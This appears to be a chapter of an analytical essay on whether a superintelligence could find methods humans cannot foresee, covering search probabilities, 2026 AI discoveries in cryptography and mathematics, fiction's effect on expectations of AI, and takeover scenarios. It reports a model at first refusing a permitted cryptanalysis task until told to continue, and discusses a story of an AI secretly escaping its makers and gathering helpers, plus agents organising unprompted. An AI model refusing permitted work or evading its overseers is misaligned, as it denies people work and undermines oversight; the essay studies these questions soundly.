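People who use the argument can partly avoid this problem by making predictions that might turn out wrong. According to Arbital, we can know some things about minds smarter than ours, and we should be able to recognise an alien machine as well designed from its efficient use of energy, even without knowing its purpose. Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, expects competing superintelligences to behave in some of the ways that economics predicts. But these predictions are about general behaviour, and they could all be true even if an AI never found a way to take over.

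The argument applies to both sides of a conflict. If an attacking AI might have methods that nobody has imagined, so might defenders with their own AIs. Someone who counts only the attacker's unknown methods will overestimate the danger. The possibility of unknown methods is a reason to be less confident in any detailed forecast, including a forecast of doom.

### How much a failed search proves

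Suppose there is a 50% chance that you left your passport in a chest with ten drawers, and that each drawer is equally likely. You open one drawer and find nothing. The passport is now slightly less likely to be in the chest, but only slightly. If *p* is the chance you started with and *s* is the share of the chest you have searched, the new chance is

*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *ps*).

With one drawer open, this comes to 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or about 47%. After five drawers it is 33%, and after nine it is 9%. The rule is simpler in terms of odds, because searching a tenth of the chest cuts them by exactly a tenth.

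Likewise, failing to imagine how an AI could do something is strong evidence that there is no method if people have considered nearly all the possible approaches, but hardly any evidence if they have considered a hundredth of them. The number of ideas they have tried matters less than how likely those ideas were to include one that works. A thousand variations on one bad idea provide little more evidence than the first.

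People also have to recognise the method when they see it. Suppose you search nine of the ten drawers in the dark and would notice the passport only a third of the time. You have effectively searched 30% of the chest, so the chance that the passport is there falls only from 50% to about 41%. This is why strong cognitive uncontainability matters. Someone who would dismiss a sketch of a working air conditioner learns little about whether one is possible from having failed to find one.

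Under the formula, people who believe a method exists also need other evidence for it, because a poor search leaves the starting probability roughly where it was. Someone who initially thought there was a one in a thousand chance of a method should still think so after a few people have failed to find one.

Nobody knows what share of the possibilities people have searched. Fields where an AI searched after experts had already searched hard can give a rough idea.

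### What AI found in 2026

Cryptography is a good field for this test because its users rely on the same inference. Mathematicians have not proved that most codes are secure, so people trust a code mainly because experts have tried to break it and failed.

Many websites prove their identity using mathematical objects called elliptic curves. In 2000 the American standards agency NIST adopted a set of these curves that depend on starting numbers, or seeds, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. The origin of the seeds was a long-standing puzzle, and some people suspected that the NSA had chosen them to hide a weakness. The usual story, according to the cryptographer Valsorda (2026) in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, was that an NSA employee named Jerry Solinas had made the seeds in 1997 by scrambling some English sentences and later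 forgot the sentences. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes Solinas's recollection of something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In 2023 Valsorda offered a reward to anyone who could find the seeds' real origin.

An Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of the company's model, Claude, without any hints. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that the model ignored the sentences and guessed that the programmer had used an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s. It compared 34 possible set-ups with the published seeds and found a pattern of zeros that had a one in 5,810 chance of arising by accident. It then ran the generator backwards to its starting point, the time on the computer's clock, and finished the whole task in less than half an hour.

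Valsorda wrote a separate program that reproduced the seeds. The discovery also makes a hidden weakness much less plausible. Even if the agency had been free to choose the moment, it would have had only about a billion (2³⁰) options, while the trick critics had proposed needed about 2⁷⁰. Nothing in the answer was beyond human experts, and someone with the right guess could probably have found it years earlier, but a false memory had led them to search in the wrong place.

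HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that would withstand quantum computers, had been through a much more systematic search. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) credits HAWK to an international team that included Leo Ducas. Experts had reviewed it for two years when another model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a weakness in about 60 hours. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work cost about $100,000, and the one researcher who guided the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

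Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether one could be found in HAWK until the model found one. This reduced the expected number of steps needed to attack a small version of HAWK from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Attacking the larger versions remained impractical, but they would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had intended.

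The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it. In Clarke's terms, this was closer to a failure of nerve than a failure of imagination, because the facts were available but nobody had fully worked out what they implied.

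The AI made the same mistake. Several copies of the model worked on HAWK together, and one of them rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. When Anthropic asked the model to improve on known attacks against AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, it at first refused to try, arguing that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. A researcher told it to keep looking, and it eventually made the best attack on a weakened version of AES 200 to 800 times faster. Even the improved attack is completely impractical, and it doesn't threaten the full cipher.

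These results fit the passport example quite well. The AI found a serious weakness in HAWK, which had been under review for two years, but only a small improvement to existing attacks on AES, which had been under attack for a quarter of a century. But the amount of searching may not be the whole explanation. Green points out that designers make ciphers like AES messy on purpose, so that nobody can untangle them, while signature schemes need a neat mathematical structure that may hide a shortcut.

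On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published AI-written proofs of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had made in 1979. The conjecture concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Larger tables produce much longer sums. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* gives the example of a table with 13 rows and columns, for which the sum has more than six billion terms. There is a fast way to calculate the determinant, but nobody had found one for the permanent.

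The AIs proved that no shortcut exists, at least among methods that use only additions and multiplications, a result mathematicians call VP ≠ VNP. This is an awkward case for both sides of the argument about imagination. People had failed for 47 years to find a shortcut and were right to suspect that there was none, but they had also failed to find the proof, which did exist.

OpenAI published further results the next day, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reported. One was a faster way to carry out the Fourier transform, a calculation that computers use to process sound and images. For more than 60 years, the best known method needed about *n* log *n* steps for *n* measurements. The new one needs about *n* √(log *n*), which for a million measurements would be roughly a quarter as many steps if everything else were equal. This is the kind of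 method that sceptics say would already have occurred to someone. OpenAI also proved that no method in a certain class can do substantially better. In response to the week's results, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP, an even more famous conjecture, felt close for the first time.

All of these discoveries come from fields where someone can check an answer without acting on the world. Valsorda could rerun the random number generator. Anyone can run the HAWK attack against a weakened version and see whether it recovers the key. The program Lean checked the proofs of VP ≠ VNP step by step. An AI working in such a field can try a great many ideas and discard the bad ones with little effort, which it could not do with a new protein or a political alliance. Checking can be slow even in these fields. Anthropic needed two researchers and nearly a month to become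 confident of an AES attack that the model had found in a week.

People could also follow the discoveries afterwards. An expert who had seen the explanation of the seeds in 2023 would have understood it at once, and Green found nothing exotic in the HAWK attack. VP ≠ VNP is slightly different. According to NDTV, no human mathematician had checked Anthropic's proof when the company released it, so people knew that it worked before they understood why. But the proof is a 70-page argument that mathematicians can read, unlike the sketch of the air conditioner in the eleventh century. The 2026 results are therefore strong evidence that AI can find methods experts have missed, but little evidence that it can find methods experts could not recognise.

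It is hard to tell how far this carries over to a conflict with people. The real world is richer than mathematics, so it probably contains more methods that nobody has thought of, but it is also much harder to search. An AI with a plan to win over a general has no program like Lean to check whether the plan will work. It can simulate the conversation, but it eventually has to approach the general, who may report it.

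## How fiction shapes what people expect of AI

Nobody has seen a superintelligence carry out a plan against human opponents, so people often start from films and novels when they try to picture one. When Yudkowsky brought up advanced AI in conversation, the first reply mentioned something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* more than half the time. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he explains why fiction is a bad place to start, even for someone who knows the events never happened.

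### How a story misleads

A novelist has to settle every detail of a story, down to the colour of someone's earrings, even if the characters don't know it. A forecaster who doesn't know which weapon would work against an alien can give a probability for each. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a parody that treats fiction like a forecast and quickly becomes unreadable. Its hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a mysterious black disc with 45%.

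Fiction writers also choose endings to suit the plot. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's remark that films rarely show humanity going extinct without warning. Such an ending may be much more likely than human heroes defeating an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

The finished story then gets a short name, which makes many separate assumptions feel like a single idea. Yudkowsky uses the mathematics of evidence to show what people skip when they ask whether the future will be like *The Matrix*. If a scenario this specific starts at odds of one in 2¹⁰⁰, and each "bit" of evidence doubles those odds, it would take 98 bits to reach one in four, enough to deserve discussion, and only a handful more to make the scenario nearly certain. Almost all the evidence is needed to single out a possibility worth discussing, and a film lets people feel that they have already done this.

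Vivid stories also lead people to overlook other possibilities. Viewers treat *The Terminator* as a historical case, citing the nuclear war that followed the building of a very smart AI as they might cite an event in another country. They do this even though they don't take the film as a prophecy, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on August 29, 1997, when its nuclear war was due. Similarly, people who have seen the Borg, the cold half-machine villains of *Star Trek*, may treat these fictional characters as evidence that computer implants would make anyone cold.

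Yudkowsky once made the mistake of treating a fictional character as evidence. In a discussion of whether implants would make people much cleverer, someone mentioned a character in a Vinge novel who had them and didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that the character wasn't real.

### Why detail makes a forecast less likely

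If a plan has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the chance that all five work is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The plan will probably fail, even though each step sounds likely. An outline such as "the AI gets its way somehow" must be at least as probable as any detailed version, because the detailed version is one of the ways it could come true.

People often judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than a simpler one that includes it. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky discusses a 1982 experiment at a forecasting congress, where most of the participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and their typical answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would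 break off relations. Their typical answer was 0.47%, more than three times as high, although the second scenario was a special case of the first.

The longer version may have reminded forecasters of a route to the crisis that they would otherwise have missed. If so, their higher estimate was reasonable, and the other group had failed to imagine that route. But someone who learns of a new route should raise their estimate of the outcome as a whole, and the particular story will still be less likely than that outcome. Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* recommends asking where each detail comes from. If a futurist's story features China, for example, how does the futurist know that it will be China?

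Stories about masterminds are especially likely to mislead people in this way. An elaborate plan can usually fail in dozens of ways, each unlikely, and the author has to describe only the one way it succeeds.

### Characters cleverer than their authors

Vinge ran into another limit of fiction early on. In an interview with Strange Horizons, Vinge recalled that "Bookworm, Run!", the first story he sold in America, was about amplifying intelligence. *Analog* magazine published it in 1966. When Vinge tried to write another story, about a human whose intelligence had grown far beyond the normal range, the editor John Campbell sent it back with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

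*Vinge law*, a reference entry that reprints Vinge's account, states Campbell's reply as a rule that a character cannot be much smarter than its author. The same reason kept people from predicting Deep Blue's moves. Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them only as children or in disguise. His later "Zones of Thought" novels avoid the problem by making even an AI less intelligent the closer it comes to the centre of the galaxy.

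The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Intelligence* entry finds that surprisingly few stories give a good idea of how a superior mind would work, so readers usually have to take the intelligence on trust. One way writers can avoid this is to start with a character far less intelligent than the reader. In Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon", a man of very low intelligence temporarily becomes a genius, and his diaries make the change convincing.

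Writers who put a genius at the centre of the action can cheat in several ways. One is to hide the plan until it has worked, as heist films do, so that the audience never has to judge it in advance and sees only how neatly its parts fit together.

Fiction writers can arrange the world so that the genius is right. When Sherlock Holmes first meets Dr Watson, he concludes from a suntan, an injured arm and a military manner that Watson has been in Afghanistan. Arthur Conan Doyle had already decided where Watson had been and could choose clues to match. A real stranger with the same tan might have hurt his arm falling off a horse in India. Yudkowsky had the same control over the facts in his short story "That Alien Message", in which clever people learn a great deal from very little data.

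*Vinge law* lists similar tricks from a writing guide by Yudkowsky. An author can plant something useful several chapters before the hero needs it, choose only puzzles that the hero can solve, and decide that an idea that only sounds good will work. The novelist Larry Niven pointed out that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. This makes faster-than-human thinking easier to write than better-than-human thinking.

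Finally, writers can make everyone else stupid. The guards don't check the van, and nobody calls headquarters to confirm a strange order. Elkus criticizes this kind of cheating in takeover stories, complaining that human folly only ever helps the machine.

All these tricks exaggerate what intelligence can do, because a real planner, unlike an author, can't choose the clues or decide that a plan will work. But other habits of fiction make a clever opponent look weaker than it might be. A film would have little story if the villain won immediately, so the villain explains the plan, leaves the hero alive, makes a convenient mistake and loses. Yudkowsky complains that *The Matrix* makes people think of robot armies and a long struggle, when a superintelligence might win almost at once. Viewers of such films may come to expect a warning, a fair fight and a fatal flaw. Authors' own limits also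 make fictional villains too weak, because even the best plan in any novel was thought of by a human.

Nobody knows which of these errors is larger, so someone who has absorbed a lot of science fiction can't correct for it by making every estimate of an AI's power a bit higher or lower, and has to look for other evidence.

### What studies of audiences have found

Yudkowsky bases his account of how films affect people mostly on conversations. According to ICDS (2018), a defence research centre in Estonia, the military analyst Paul Scharre had a similar impression and wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron had not made the *Terminator* films. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure the effect.

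The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter wrote on the politics website Good Authority about an experiment in which they asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. They tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers. They also asked which popular films and series people had seen, including several with killer robots. Half the sample answered this before the question about weapons, so that science fiction would be fresh in their minds, and the other half answered it afterwards.

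Neither the name nor the order made a significant difference overall. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons. Reminding them of it first strengthened their opposition, but only among the most devoted fans.

Young and Carpenter controlled the wording and the order, so this is fairly good evidence that a brief reminder of science fiction has little effect on most people. It can't show what decades of robot films have done, because people in both halves of the sample had grown up with them. The difference between fans and everyone else is only a correlation, since nobody assigned people to watch more or fewer films. It may exist because people who already distrust military technology enjoy films in which it goes wrong.

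*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports a University of Texas survey of 1,222 Americans from the spring of 2020. From a list of things AI can do, 624 people chose replacing human jobs, and 228, or about 19%, chose taking over the world. People who said they learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that it could take over. These results support a much weaker claim than the one in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*, which cited the study as evidence that entertainment "strongly shapes" how people see AI.

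Nader and colleagues did find a difference between people who thought entertainment portrayed AI realistically and people who did not:

| Belief about AI | Think entertainment is realistic | Think it is unrealistic |
|---|---|---|
| It could take over the world | 24% (108 of 455) | 19% (33 of 175) |
| It could replace human jobs | 54% (247 of 455) | 69% (120 of 175) |
| Optimistic about its future (of those who took a side) | 83% (300 of 362) | 64% (77 of 121) |

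The paper reports the difference in views on takeover as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.005. But a standard chi-square test on the published counts gives about 0.19, so chance could easily explain the difference. People who found the films realistic were also more optimistic, which does not fit well with the idea that films frighten people. Even a reliable correlation would not show that films had changed anyone's mind, because someone who already expects AI to become very powerful may find the films realistic for that reason.

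News may also shape what people expect of AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found that Americans who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as social progress and also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box.

Attitudes to AI are different from beliefs about what it can do. Someone might oppose autonomous weapons because they expect the weapons to be clumsy and shoot the wrong people. The Texas question about taking over the world comes closer to measuring beliefs about capability, but someone who said yes could have been thinking of a lone mastermind, an army of robots or something else. Neither survey measured whether fiction makes people overestimate what a clever mind could do by planning and persuasion alone.

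In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) distinguished what people can imagine from what they expect. They interviewed 60 university students in Budapest who were not studying science or technology, 30 in 2021–22 and 30 in 2024–25. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student thought would probably happen.

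Fifty of the 60 interviewees brought up science fiction without being prompted. It helped them describe bad futures quickly and vividly, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" They found good futures much harder to describe, and the ones they came up with tended to resemble the present with better household gadgets. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "imagination gap". Films also influenced people who had not seen them, including a student who felt influenced by *The Terminator*. Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them had mentioned it in their interviews.

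Few of the students expected the films to come true. Only two thought science fiction was highly realistic, while six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most saw some truth in it, and they tended to place the worst outcomes one or two centuries away. Students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied more on their own experience of AI and less on films. Sixty students in one city can't represent the public, and interviews can't prove that films caused the gap. Still, the interviews suggest that fiction affects which futures people think of more than which ones they expect.

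Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. Drezner's *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* quotes Matthew Green, the cryptographer who assessed Claude's attack on HAWK, who once divided people in AI safety into those with concerns about biased content, which might be addressable, and those who "saw Terminator too many times". In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, almost all the experts said that superintelligence belonged more to fiction than to reality, and most described AI as narrow and far from human intelligence. Since then, AI systems have found proofs and cryptographic attacks that human experts had missed. Resemblance to a film was a poor reason either to expect such results or to rule them out.

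### Whether it matters that the idea came from fiction

A stronger objection is that fiction produced the fear of superintelligence. *Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2024) traces this fear to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control in the way that Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes. The novel is a satire in which people are so afraid of machines that they destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. Butler explained that the passage mocked a misleading analogy between machines and living things. According to Heffernan, Turing did not recognize the satire. Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good also recommended taking science fiction seriously at times, in the work that introduced the "ultraintelligent machine".

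Heffernan concludes that people in the AI industry read fiction literally and use it in place of scientific evidence. Heffernan also suggests that they fear rogue machines because they can't admit the harm their industry does to society and the environment.

The usual reply is that an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. *What fiction does within and outside technoscience* (Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert, 2026) makes a charge related to Heffernan's, describing human-level AI as a "sociotechnical fiction", something unproven that researchers and investors treat as fact. But it also credits *Star Trek* with inspiring the mobile phone and 3D printing, both of which work.

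Turing also argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Whether these reasons are good doesn't depend on what Butler meant by the laundry press. Even if the psychological explanation correctly describes why people hold a belief, the belief could still be right. An industry could damage the environment and also build dangerous machines. Some evidence now comes from real events, such as the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents organised themselves without anyone asking them to.

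Heffernan's history does count against beliefs that rest on little besides fiction. Films need villains, and a single cunning mind fits that role better than Karnofsky's workforce of 300 million competent office workers. Someone who finds the lone mastermind more natural only because it is familiar from films should not rely on that feeling.

Fiction could also influence what AI does. Scientific American describes research at the MIT Media Lab in which people who expected a chatbot to be manipulative set off a hostile exchange that led it to behave as they expected. If this happens more widely, stories about treacherous machines could be slightly self-fulfilling, although that would not make them good forecasts when they were written.

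### Scenarios as arguments

Some people who warn about AI deliberately use fiction. One of the three parts of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story about an AI called Sable, which secretly escapes its makers' control, gathers money and human helpers, and creates a crisis that makes people depend on it. The critical essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book offers parables and fiction where readers would expect evidence. A review in Lawfare found the prose persuasive but the central thesis unproven, partly because the book doesn't settle whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

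Yudkowsky and Soares don't present the story as a forecast. In *Resources for Part II*, they warn readers against fixating on one narrative, and in *Why did you pick this setup?* they accept that any guess about the exact path is likely to be wrong. They say the story follows one of Sable's many options, chosen arbitrarily because all the paths lead to the same end.

This defence is sound if there are many separate paths. If an AI had three plans like the five-step one, each with an independent 33% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 70% of the time, since 1 − 0.67³ ≈ 0.70. If all three began with the same step, such as avoiding notice, and that step had an 80% chance of working, the total would fall to about 64%. Adding more plans that share the step could never raise the total above the step's own chance of working, whether that is 80% or 10%.

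The steps that stories about masterminds have in common are usually the disputed ones, such as the AI staying hidden and getting people to do what it wants. A story can't show that these steps are likely to succeed, because its author decides that they do. It can still refute the claim that an AI has no conceivable way to win, since that takes only one route with no impossible step.

AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how a video version changed the plot, partly to simplify it and partly to bring the AI closer to existing systems. The book's argument evidently doesn't depend on every detail of Sable's route. But the video retells a story whose ending its makers already knew, so it is not independent evidence that different routes lead to that ending.

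In a review on Astral Codex Ten, the writer Scott Alexander criticised the Sable story as unnecessarily dramatic science fiction. Its AI suddenly becomes much more capable because of a new technique that Alexander doesn't think exists. He argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares consider such a technique likely, they should defend that claim directly, because it is where they disagree with more moderate people. If they don't, the technique only serves to produce the ending they want, and each further twist gives readers another chance to stop believing the story.

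Alexander prefers *AI 2027*, a scenario he worked on himself, in which an AI gradually goes wrong during a company's internal testing, the company releases it for ordinary commercial reasons, and people hand over more and more of the economy to it because doing so is profitable. Alexander calls this story boring and means it as praise. He suspects the Sable story relies on dramatic turns because Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from 2005, who thought nobody would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet or let it near a factory.

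A boring story can mislead people too. *AI 2027* also contains many details that must all come true, and readers may examine them less carefully because none seems strange. Its main advantage as an argument is that its team published dated figures with it, such as the *Compute Forecast*'s estimate of how many copies of an AI a leading company could run by the end of 2027. People will be able to check that estimate, whereas the Sable story makes no comparable dated prediction.

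## How much can be inferred from little evidence?

A mastermind that starts with only an internet connection has to learn about the world before it can change it. If it could work out most of what it needed from a few clues, it would rarely have to run experiments or ask questions that might give it away. The best-known argument that a superintelligence could do this is a short story by Yudkowsky.

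### A message in the stars

*That Alien Message*, published in 2008, is set in a world where the average person has an IQ of 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker. One star at a time becomes exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, with the changes timed to reach Earth one second apart. People record them as ones and zeros, or bits. The flickering stops after a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits.

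The bits fall into groups of 32, neighbouring groups resemble each other, and the message roughly repeats every 512 groups, like the rows of a picture. After years of work, two theories remain. The grid is either a flat image of objects in five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, in which a fixed rule determines each cell from its neighbours. A second grid arrives ten years later, and its first 128 bits are strong evidence against the automaton theory. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as people expect.

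Over the following ages, the humans realise that the alien senders are slow and not very bright. The humans talk their way onto the senders' internet and secretly build machines in the senders' world, within three of the senders' days. In the story, the humans stand for a superintelligence and the aliens stand for us.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using evidence efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple".

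The plot can't support this claim, since an author controls the facts, but the story also contains an argument about evidence in general.

### What one bit can do

Suppose you are considering many hypotheses, and each one predicts whether the next bit will be a 1 or a 0. Let *p* be the total probability of the hypotheses that predict a 1. With probability *p* the bit is a 1 and eliminates the other 1 − *p*. With probability 1 − *p* it is a 0 and eliminates *p*. On average, the bit eliminates

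*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

of the probability. This is never more than half, and it reaches half only when the hypotheses are evenly split. A lucky bit can do better. If hypotheses with a total probability of one-eighth predict a 1, and a 1 arrives, seven-eighths of the probability disappears at once. But that happens only one time in eight, and such a bit eliminates about 22% on average.

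Thirty well-chosen bits are enough to pick one hypothesis from a billion, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. The first grid in the story has 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte, which is less than most phone photos. In principle, that is enough to pick one hypothesis from 2⁴¹⁹⁴³⁰⁴, a number with more than 1.2 million digits.

The amount anyone can learn from a given amount of data is limited, but the limit is very high. Yudkowsky complains that people who hear of a limit assume it is close to human ability. He also gives two conditions that matter a great deal for the apple example. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit unrelated to a question can't help answer it.

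### A perfect method that nobody can run

Yudkowsky's standard for the perfect use of evidence is Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It treats every possible explanation as a computer program that prints observations. Each additional bit of length halves a program's starting weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. The method discards any program whose output doesn't match the data, then predicts what comes next by averaging the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

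For example, suppose the data so far are 010101010101. One program prints 01 for ever, so it predicts a 0 next. Another prints 01 six times and then only ones, so it predicts a 1. Both fit the data, but the second needs extra instructions, so the method favours the first.

No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method. There are infinitely many programs, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will run forever. A computer waiting for a program's next bit would sometimes have no way to know whether to keep waiting. A proof by contradiction shows the same thing. If a computer could run Solomonoff's method, someone could write a short program that used it to find the likelier next bit and then printed the opposite. That program is one of the explanations the method covers, so the method should soon predict its output correctly, but every prediction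 would be wrong.

Approximations quickly become impractical too, because there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible programs of 300 bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. One participant in an online discussion of the apple guessed that the laws of general relativity would fit into a kilobyte, or about 8,000 bits. If so, a few video frames might contain enough bits to single out the right laws, but a machine would need a good way to narrow the search, because it could not try every possibility.

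Programs that find laws in data often rely on knowledge supplied by the people who write them. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson presented a program that recovered laws of motion from measurements of swinging pendulums, supposedly without any prior knowledge of physics. In 2012 Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer showed that the program's search already incorporated Newton's second law and other standard equations of mechanics.

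Yudkowsky doesn't propose Solomonoff induction as an AI design. He would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will ever come close to using its evidence with full efficiency.

### What a falling apple leaves out

In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that the claim about the apple was wrong, or at least misleading. The first few frames would teach a superintelligence a lot. Two frames of a slightly turning apple might show that it is a solid, three-dimensional object, because the markings near its middle move further than those near its edge. A third frame might show that the apple was speeding up. But frames repeat one another, so someone who has watched 20 of them learns very little from the 21st. Most of the discoveries in *That Alien Message* also come from the early grids. More detail doesn't always help either, since, as titotal points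 out, a 400-megapixel camera records hardly anything useful in a dark room with the lens cap on.

A bigger problem is that a falling apple doesn't show masses attracting each other, which is the central idea of Newton's theory of gravity. Two apples of 0.1 kilograms each, half a metre apart, attract each other with a force of

*F* = *Gm*² ÷ *r*² = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

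Dividing the force by the mass of one apple gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. After ten seconds, each apple would have moved about 1.3 nanometres towards the other. If each pixel of the video covers a millimetre, that is about 1/750,000 of a pixel. The original post gives a smaller acceleration because it leaves out the division by mass, but its conclusion still holds.

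Air makes the measurement hopeless. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times the gravitational pull of the other apple. Averaging over a huge number of videos might not remove this error, because two apples side by side could alter the airflow in a way that always pushes them together. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between metal balls in the 1790s, he needed a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts, and according to titotal, nobody could conduct such an experiment by accident.

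A superintelligence watching the two apples would see them speed up equally in the same direction without approaching each other. If it knew nothing about the Earth, it might reasonably count this against the idea that masses attract. It could explain the video in other ways:

- The ground pulls on everything with a constant force.
- Objects speed up by nature unless something stops them.
- The camera is inside an accelerating spaceship.

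To reach Newton's explanation from webcam footage of a falling apple, a superintelligence would have to imagine an unseen body roughly 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in the picture, with its centre millions of metres away. One reader of the post didn't find this so implausible, because a clever mind would expect the universe to extend beyond the frame. But guessing that the body exists would not reveal how its pull changes with distance. A webcam could not detect how much the pull grows as an apple falls one metre, which is about 3 parts in ten million under Newton's law and would be about 5 parts in ten million if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square.

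Telling Newton's theory from Einstein's is harder still, since their predictions for a falling apple differ by roughly one part in a billion. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) describes the observations that favoured Einstein. Mercury's orbit shifts by 43 arcseconds a century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's theory predicts, and starlight passing near the sun bends twice as much as a Newtonian estimate predicts. Astronomers checked the bending during an eclipse in 1919. They learned more about this question from a few photographs of the right stars than they could have from years of apple videos, because hardly any of the information in the videos bears on it.

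The post's pictures of an apple and some grass, which readers could study for clues, are also a trap, because they were computer-generated without using either theory of gravity. A mind that confidently derived general relativity from them would have been wrong about how the images arose. Some readers replied that even a fake apple is evidence about the real universe, because its laws must allow people to exist and make pictures of apples. That is true in principle, but using that evidence would require working out which possible laws of physics lead to people, which is close to running Solomonoff induction.

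### Prior knowledge

Yudkowsky's claim is weaker than the one his critic mainly attacks. He wrote that general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration", and he allowed that Newton's theory might rank higher. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out the necessary geometry before Einstein needed it, so a mind that had explored enough mathematics might well think of the theory. The critic replies that a monkey at a typewriter could also write down the right equations, and that what matters is whether the AI could use them to achieve anything.

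How much evidence an AI needs to confirm a theory depends on how many other hypotheses it is considering. If general relativity is one of a hundred equally likely candidates, seven well-chosen bits could confirm it, and the AI would know what to look for. If it is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the AI would need a thousand such bits and would have little reason to look for evidence about general relativity in particular.

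Another reply is that general relativity may not be as complicated as it seems. One reader argued that its equations are short to anyone familiar with curved geometry, and that people find Newton's theory simpler partly because of how they learn physics. A mind that already knew quantum field theory might find Einstein's gravity the more natural guess. titotal agreed that general relativity could count as simpler for someone who knew everything Einstein did, but saw no way to get that knowledge from three frames. The reader didn't defend the three-frame claim either. The two nearly agreed that how much a mind can learn from a new observation depends largely on what it already knows.

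A real AI would start with everything humanity has written, including the results of Cavendish's experiment and the 1919 eclipse observations. The post concedes that any real AI would be far less constrained than its imaginary one. Even in *That Alien Message*, the humans read the senders' physics papers and learn more from the senders' experiments than the senders did.

AI is already very good at physics problems that need no new evidence. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a Russian news article, reports a test with 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would take a world-class expert nearly a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, for less than $3 each on average. Physicists first marked several of its answers wrong, then found the mistakes in their own solutions. No model solved the last problem, which was to recover a differential equation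 from a given curve. As with the apple, a model had to work backwards from what something looks like to the law behind it, and the problem's ambiguous wording made the search harder.

The other 49 problems called for known methods, so they don't show whether an AI could invent a new theory. They do suggest that an AI could work out the consequences of existing theories far more cheaply than people can.

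### When watching is not enough

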